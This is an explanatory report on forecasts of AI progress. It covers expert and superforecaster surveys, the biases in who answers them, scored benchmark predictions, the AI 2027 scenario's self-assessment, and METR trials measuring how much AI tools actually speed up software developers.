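Some differences between forecast dates are reasonable because the forecasts have different targets. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems could do given shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do 90 percent of these tasks within 25 years, and a 50 percent chance that it could do 99 percent within 50 years. Two researchers who agree about the technology could therefore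 give dates 25 years apart if one takes "human-level" to mean 90 percent of tasks and the other takes it to mean 99 percent.

### What the median dates can support

A single date for a whole group also depends on statistical choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The choice of method sometimes matters little, as when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by a different method and got 2058 instead of 2061. It mattered much more in a survey from 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median date for a 50 percent chance of machines that can do most human professions was 2040, but the mean was 2081. The mean was later because a few people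 named years centuries away, while nobody could name a year before 2012.

The inconsistencies show that at least some of the dates are wrong, but not whether they are too early or too late. A supporter of the underestimation argument can take 2042 as the researchers' real view and conclude that 2098 is far too late, and a supporter of the biased-forecaster argument can do the reverse. Both dates could also be too early, or both too late.

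Changes in forecasts over time are more reliable than the forecast dates, provided the wording stays the same. The 13-year shift for high-level machine intelligence between 2022 and 2023 was statistically significant among respondents given fixed probabilities. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* accepts the general movement towards earlier dates, which it also finds in prediction markets and in models based on computing power. It advises against relying on precise dates and suggests using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for.

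The latest AI Impacts median is also older than its publication date suggests, since the answers predate nearly all the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the more recent round of April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

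The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, an outcome with an 80 percent chance. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall forecast of 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance would reach 50 percent in about 2057. The AI Impacts forecast has no such condition, because its method fits curves that eventually reach 100 percent.

The panel's median is later than the AI Impacts median of 2042, although its target is easier in several respects. The panel's AGI must outperform 90 percent of professionals, but it only has to do so on at least 90 percent of tasks in non-physical work, and it can cost up to five times as much as human labour. The difference in medians may come from the wording, the choice of respondents, or both. The dates for some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts have passed, and checking those forecasts against what happened is a better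 test of its accuracy than any comparison with other surveys.

### Early dates among specialists

People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to make a career of building it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses this idea to estimate how far off experts' predicted dates might be. It assumes that a person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other influences, such as general optimism or beliefs about the history of technology. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, its members will expect earlier dates than equally knowledgeable people chosen at random. Researchers who specialise in AGI have made two such choices, first to enter AI and then to work on its most ambitious goal.

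The database of published predictions fits this account. The median AGI researcher named a date about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. AI researchers named dates several decades earlier than people outside the field did, though these samples were small and hard to classify.

AI Impacts argues that when groups' predictions differ, most of the error is in the smaller group's predictions. For example, if 90 of 100 equally well-informed people expect AGI in 2070 and 10 expect it in 2050, the average is 2068. If only the ten optimists become AGI researchers, their predictions are 18 years earlier than the average and everyone else's are 2 years later. Published predictions would still average 2068 if each group published in proportion to its size, but AGI researchers publish far more than their share. Of 41 statements in the database since 2000, 13 came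 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. AI Impacts concludes that predictions collected from statements and surveys are probably too early "by roughly decades".

This estimate applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, so a forecast that others can recalculate from public data should be less biased. It also assumes that the gap is mostly bias, although AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out. If AGI researchers know something that others don't, their dates may be more accurate. The calculation also measures how far specialists are from average opinion, not from the truth. If most people underestimate exponential growth, as the laboratory experiments suggest they might, the optimists could be the least mistaken.

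Experts can look optimistic or pessimistic about the pace of AI, depending on which outsiders they are compared with. In a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for high-level machine intelligence, while non-experts gave 2039. The non-experts were readers of an online article about a program that had beaten professional poker players, so they were hardly typical of the public. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of forecasts, according to Portfolio.

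Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how a like-minded group can dominate a result. They invited about 550 people from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. The AGI group made up a fifth of those invited but two fifths of those who answered. Its median date was 2040, the same as the median for the whole survey, while the other groups' medians ranged from 2048 to 2050.

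Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. The conference a person attended significantly predicted every forecast in the survey. Job type (student, academic, engineer or executive) did not significantly predict the dates, but with only 45 complete answers from the human-level AI conference, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

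### Who answers, and who does not

Even a carefully chosen list of researchers can give a misleading result if people with certain views are more likely to reply. Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and 10 percent in the latest round. One reader commented under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, that researchers who aren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Another reader replied that the results would change much only if people with one view were two or three times as likely to respond, and thought this implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI.

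The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2047 were twice as likely to answer as people who expected it later. They would then make up half of the respondents but only a third of the researchers invited, and the true median would be later than 2047.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that any such effect is probably small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of people who answered at least one question reached the end. Much of the argument concerns answers about the risk of human extinction, so it is less informative about dates. The *FAQ* also denies that the organisers' funders influenced the survey. Grace says such work attracts funding easily and that much of the money goes to paying respondents.

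The measured differences in who responded mostly suggest that the published forecast dates are later than the whole field would give. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably under-represents the leading AI companies, because their researchers now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample.

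Selection may therefore skew different sources in opposite directions. Published predictions over-represent people who think AGI is close enough to write about, while large surveys of conference authors may leave out many of the people with the shortest timelines.

### Employers, colleagues and careers

The clearest evidence on how researchers' views differ by employer comes from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Many participants said their colleagues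 thought as they did.

Several explanations could account for this split. Participants at the companies described selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there. One credited experience inside the companies, where people had seen earlier objections to AI turn out to be wrong. Sceptics pointed to incentives, since companies that depend on investors gain from exaggerating what their systems can do. These explanations could all be true, and interviews conducted at a single point in time cannot distinguish between them.

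Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people before and after they change jobs. If selection explains the shorter timelines, people who join AI companies should already have shorter timelines than the colleagues they leave behind. If experience or incentives explain them, people's timelines should shorten after the move. Zhang and colleagues matched the answers that 49 people gave in 2016 and 2019, and found that their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, and the group was too small to reveal much about the effect of employers.

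Social pressure can make academics sound more doubtful about an intelligence explosion than they are, the opposite of the effect commercial pressure can have on company researchers. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raised the idea risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which people take a lack of criticism for a lack of knowledge. A company researcher said that academics feared losing funding if they discussed such ideas, whereas company leaders encouraged the discussion.

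This disadvantage may have shrunk as concern about AI has become more common. In AI Impacts' survey answers from December 2024, 34 percent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 34 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the difference between their results does not measure a trend.

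There were too few interviews to show how much an employer affects a forecast. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues also used an AI model, Claude, to sort participants' positions into categories. The RAND review points out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, so belonging to a group may shift a person's forecast but doesn't determine it. A motive to exaggerate also doesn't show that a person's forecast is false.

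### Answers about an explosion itself

Surveys can separate how fast machines would improve after reaching high-level machine intelligence from when they will reach it by asking people to assume that it already exists. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years. AI Impacts asked a similar question about machines vastly better than people in all professions.

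| Respondents | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |

In this survey, people at the AGI conferences and the most cited authors differed by only ten years in their median date for high-level machine intelligence, but their 30-year forecasts of what would follow it differed by 40 percentage points. That part of the forecast matters most for an intelligence explosion. Both groups still thought a jump within two years unlikely.

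AI Impacts also described to respondents the argument that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" (41 to 60 percent) of being broadly correct. Short-term forecasts were more cautious when the question did not spell out the argument. Respondents then gave a 20 percent chance of dramatically faster technological progress worldwide within two years, and an 80 percent chance within 30 years.

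These answers are not strictly inconsistent, because five years is longer than two and the feedback question assumes that AI does nearly all the research. But describing how an event might happen can make it seem more likely, so the explanation may partly account for the even chance. Grace and colleagues conclude that, overall, the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

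Forecasters gave lower figures for a more limited acceleration. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent and superforecasters 8 percent. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They saw a link between automating research and faster progress, but most doubted that progress would triple in speed even in those scenarios.

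The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also distinguished what was possible from what they expected. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Participants familiar with Chinese AI research described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, although the large surveys find that researchers educated in Asia expect high-level machine intelligence earlier than those educated in North America. People can evidently expect human-level AI soon without expecting an explosion.

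In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI and self-improvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 percent thought AGI already existed and another 44 percent expected it within five years. These answers look far earlier than the AI Impacts dates, but the poll defined AGI more loosely, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. More than half also said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent must believe this while also thinking that AGI exists or will arrive within five years.

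About 26 percent of the researchers said AI could already improve itself recursively, meaning it could help create a better version that can continue the process with little human intervention. Only about 6 percent thought that superintelligence, far beyond the best human experts in many fields, already existed. So at least a fifth of those polled think AI can already improve itself but has not produced an intelligence explosion.

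## Forecasts of AI progress that can now be scored

Surveys can show that researchers give inconsistent answers, but finding out whether they expect too much or too little progress requires comparing their forecasts with outcomes. Since 2021, several groups have forecast smaller steps in AI, such as the best score on a particular test, and the dates for many of those forecasts have now passed.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

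In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems). MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Of the other two, one tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos, and the other tests whether it can classify images altered to mislead it. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

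In 2021, the best system solved 6.9 percent of the MATH problems. Forecasters expected the record to be 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent in 2025, but it had already reached 50.3 percent by June 2022. On MMLU, they expected 57.1 percent and the best system reached 67.5 percent. Both results fell outside the ranges that forecasters had thought 90 percent likely. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on videos but slower on altered images, where the best system reached 66.6 percent instead of the expected 70.4 percent.

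Google published Minerva, a language model that raised the record on MATH from about 7 to 50 percent, on the day the forecast closed. Had Google published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have counted as too high instead of too low, but the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the following months.

The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without those limits. The score AI reached in 2022 was near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

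Forecasts improved after this surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for the following summer, which he reviewed in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The MATH record reached 69.6 percent, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU record was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU, with a median of 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74 percent.

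### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams for four months and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

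Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about anything else. Both groups forecast when a single system would be able to hold a two-hour conversation without judges detecting that it was a machine, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and quickly learn an Atari game. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert said 2046. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and AI experts gave 9 percent. At most nine AI experts answered each question, so their figures are rough.

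Some of the longer-term answers were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median rose to 3.8 percent in another question, which described such growth as "transformative AI" and set the deadline at 2070, although an earlier deadline cannot make the event more likely. The experts as a whole made a larger error of the same kind, giving 10 percent for 2100 and 16 percent for 2070.

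By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did far better than superforecasters or AI experts expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Superforecasters had given the results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent respectively, and AI experts 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent.

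These four errors were large, but they are not independent evidence. If the benchmark probabilities refer to scores at least as high as those reached, all three scores fell in roughly the top fifth of what superforecasters expected. If the scores were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 125 times (0.2³ = 0.008). But the same language models were tested on all three benchmarks. If one advance raised every score together, the result would happen by chance up to one time in five.

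Forecasters in the tournament overestimated progress on some other technologies. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Exponential growth bias could explain the errors about AI, but if it explained forecasting errors in general, the carbon removal forecasts should have been too low as well.

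Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the subject. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

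### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Superforecasters expected less AI progress than most other groups. The 421 respondents to a survey at the start of 2025 were at the other extreme. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, scored their predictions in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

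The forecasters' median predictions were close to the actual results on two of five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7 percent. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where human experts score 1, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They underestimated progress on cybersecurity and computer use, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

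Survey respondents made their largest errors about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

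The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel underestimated progress on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

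The benchmark regularly receives new problems, so later models may score lower on a harder set. The result also came from only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous top four models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. Each problem was worth almost 7 percentage points, so the experts' 14 percent meant about two problems. Their forecast for the record score was clearly too low, but five solved problems are weak evidence that AI ability had jumped ahead by years.

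In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The experts' forecast implies doubling about every seven months, close to the average rate since 2019. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the record rises by more than about 20 minutes in the rest of 2026, the experts' forecast will have been too low.

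People have also forecast when AI would match the best forecasters. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In early 2026 the institute's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

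Cowen's date looks much better than the other so far. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus had beaten a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. But four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot, so the bots are now roughly as good as the best people but not clearly better.

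### How *AI 2027* has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It compares how fast each quantity changed in reality with how fast it changed in the scenario. Progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months.

The authors used this figure to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, the two events would take about 32 and 51 months, moving them to late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved them further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

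The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged within categories first. The published graph of coding time horizons contained an error, so that forecast's grade is 66 percent against the published curve and 104 percent against the curve the model should have produced. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project argued that its low grade for the speed-up from AI tools may be too harsh. It had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, so later progress had to make up for that mistake before it could count as on schedule.

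*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Its authors later judged this prediction more strictly than at least one outsider did, giving the best actual score as 74.5 percent, from Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports 80 percent for the same model and 82 percent for a slightly later one, and calls the prediction remarkably close. The higher figures probably come from runs in which the model made several attempts and submitted the best one.

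In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace, with 75 percent as a working figure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The missed SWE-bench prediction was among these, so the change from 65 to 75 percent doesn't by itself show that progress had sped up. They also acknowledged that some of the scenario's predictions for mid-2026 were wrong. China had not, as far as they could tell, merged its AI projects into one national effort, and AI companies' security was weaker than the scenario had assumed.

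When a scenario predicts progress too early, some of its authors may have expected it later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario.

### Moving dates for general AI

Forecast dates for general AI cannot be scored yet, but changes in them show how forecasters have responded to news. When the 2022 tournament ended, the median forecast on Metaculus was 2028 for "weak" general AI and 2040 for "strong" general AI. The tournament's definition was stricter than the weak one and looser than the strong one, yet its superforecasters predicted 2060.

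The forecast date for strong general AI then moved much closer. By 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, questions of this kind implied a wait of about five years, or until roughly 2030. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus community gave a 25 percent chance by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. That median is about three years later than the 2030 date, though the two sources may not use exactly the same question. Forecast dates normally move somewhat later when no relevant news arrives.

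Several people who expected early dates also became more cautious in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to about 15 percent. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also moved its dates later. It reversed direction in April 2026, when its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates earlier again after METR's November report on Anthropic.

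People who were simply attached to an early date probably would not move it three years away when progress was slower than they expected. But large swings within a year suggest that these forecasts depend heavily on the latest few results, so a forecast of a precise month deserves little trust.

### Who erred in which direction

The table collects the main forecasts. "Too low" means that AI, or the other technology in question, progressed faster than the group expected.

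| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too low |
| AI experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened | Too low |
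| Superforecasters, 2022 | Carbon removed from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million | Too high |
| Climate experts, 2022 | Carbon removed from air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million | Too high |
| Mostly early-date respondents, 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Mostly early-date respondents, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
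| Mostly early-date respondents, 2025 | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Open, probably too low |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
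| *AI 2027* | Overall pace in 2025 | 100% | About 65% | Too high |

At first sight, the results support both the underestimation argument and the biased-forecaster argument. Typical experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks, while the best-known story of an intelligence explosion had progress happening faster than it did.

But the errors differ greatly in size. In 2022 AI nearly reached the MATH score that forecasters expected in 2025, about three years early. It reached the expert panel's programming score for 2030 almost five years early. Nine months after *AI 2027* was published, actual progress was about three months behind its scenario. These figures come from different tests and periods, so the comparison is rough, but they make it hard to argue that *AI 2027* predicted the near future less accurately than the typical expert.

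People who take an intelligence explosion seriously have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, then made new predictions in January 2026. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast of the 50 percent time horizon already looked clearly too conservative.

An influential model that Cotra published in 2020 contained a larger error in the same direction. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. He found that Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices well but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year. Alexander put the true rate at 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms would improve by a factor of less than 4 at the first rate and 243 at the second. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an older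 image-recognition task, where most of the easy gains had already been made, while progress at the frontier was much faster.

The direction of the errors therefore tracks the type of question more closely than the type of forecaster. Most groups' forecasts of test scores and revenue were too low. Forecasts that were too high often concerned wider effects, such as public concern, government action in China, or how much AI speeds up research. The exceptions on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect a ceiling on scores. All the models Epoch AI had tested together solved only 87 percent of the benchmark's problems, slightly less than the 88 percent that respondents expected from a single model.

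### What benchmark scores cannot settle

Benchmarks are an unusual sample of what AI has to learn. Researchers tend to build them around tasks that have clear answers and that current systems do badly but could improve at, and companies then compete for the highest score. The altered-images benchmark attracted less commercial effort, and progress on it was slower than forecasters expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years and that test questions leak into training data, so a high score can exaggerate a model's ability. Forecasters could therefore underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right about when AI will do a researcher's whole job.

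Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't show who is right about the long term, because people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores imply. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risk from AI or other threats. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

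Elon Musk has predicted general AI by the end of 2026, and Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction about a 6 percent chance. The tournament's question of whether Bostrom will affirm that general AI exists closes in 2030. AI experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. If he does affirm it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' forecast will be only slightly better, at 99 percent against 91. So if the early dates pass without general AI, that will do little to show which group judged the risk better.

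None of these results tests the claim that AI progress feeds on itself. Models could have improved as fast as they did because companies spent more on chips and people, with little help from AI. To test the claim, forecasters would have to predict how much faster progress will become once AI does a given share of the research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a first attempt at this with eight experts and ten superforecasters, but the study was small and meant mainly to find out where they disagreed.

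*AI 2027* predicts that AI would make software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coding about twice as fast. The speed-up for research as a whole would be smaller, because experiments also need computing power. His estimate is a judgement based partly on a survey of how much Anthropic's employees think AI speeds up their own work.

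## Trials comparing perceived and measured speed-up from AI

Like Kokotajlo's estimate, many forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on what people believe about their own work. To judge whether AI progress will speed up further AI progress, a forecaster needs to know how much AI already speeds up AI research, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the researchers. If they overstate how much AI helps them, the forecast will include that error even if the rest of the calculation is careful.

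The speed-up from AI can be tested by experiment, unlike most inputs to forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Experimenters can allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others, time the work, and compare the measured speed-up with what people believed it was.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 experienced software developers, who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task, so they could not save AI for the tasks that suited it. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in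 AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers also described the trial to outside experts and offered them money for accurate predictions of the result.

| Source of the estimate | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast | −24% |
| The developers, looking back | −20% |
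| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but after the study the developers believed that AI had cut it to 80. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they were good at telling long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI helped. Unlike the planning fallacy, this error persisted after they had done the work.

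Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to find out where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of AI's suggestions. The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of the projects, the projects' size, AI's unreliability, and its lack of contributors' unwritten knowledge. Why the developers failed to notice the slowdown is less clear. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have assumed that it was also faster.

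The trial is strong evidence for part of the biased-forecaster argument, because it compared people's beliefs with a measured result, and specialists in machine learning erred in the same direction as everyone else. It is weaker evidence about how much AI helps in general, because it included only 16 developers, who knew their code unusually well, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent. In a 2024 trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 percent, though with a wide confidence interval (*How much does AI impact development speed?*). Becker and colleagues think that people who start a small project or work on unfamiliar code may gain a lot. They also expected better AI systems to speed up even the developers they had studied.

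### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

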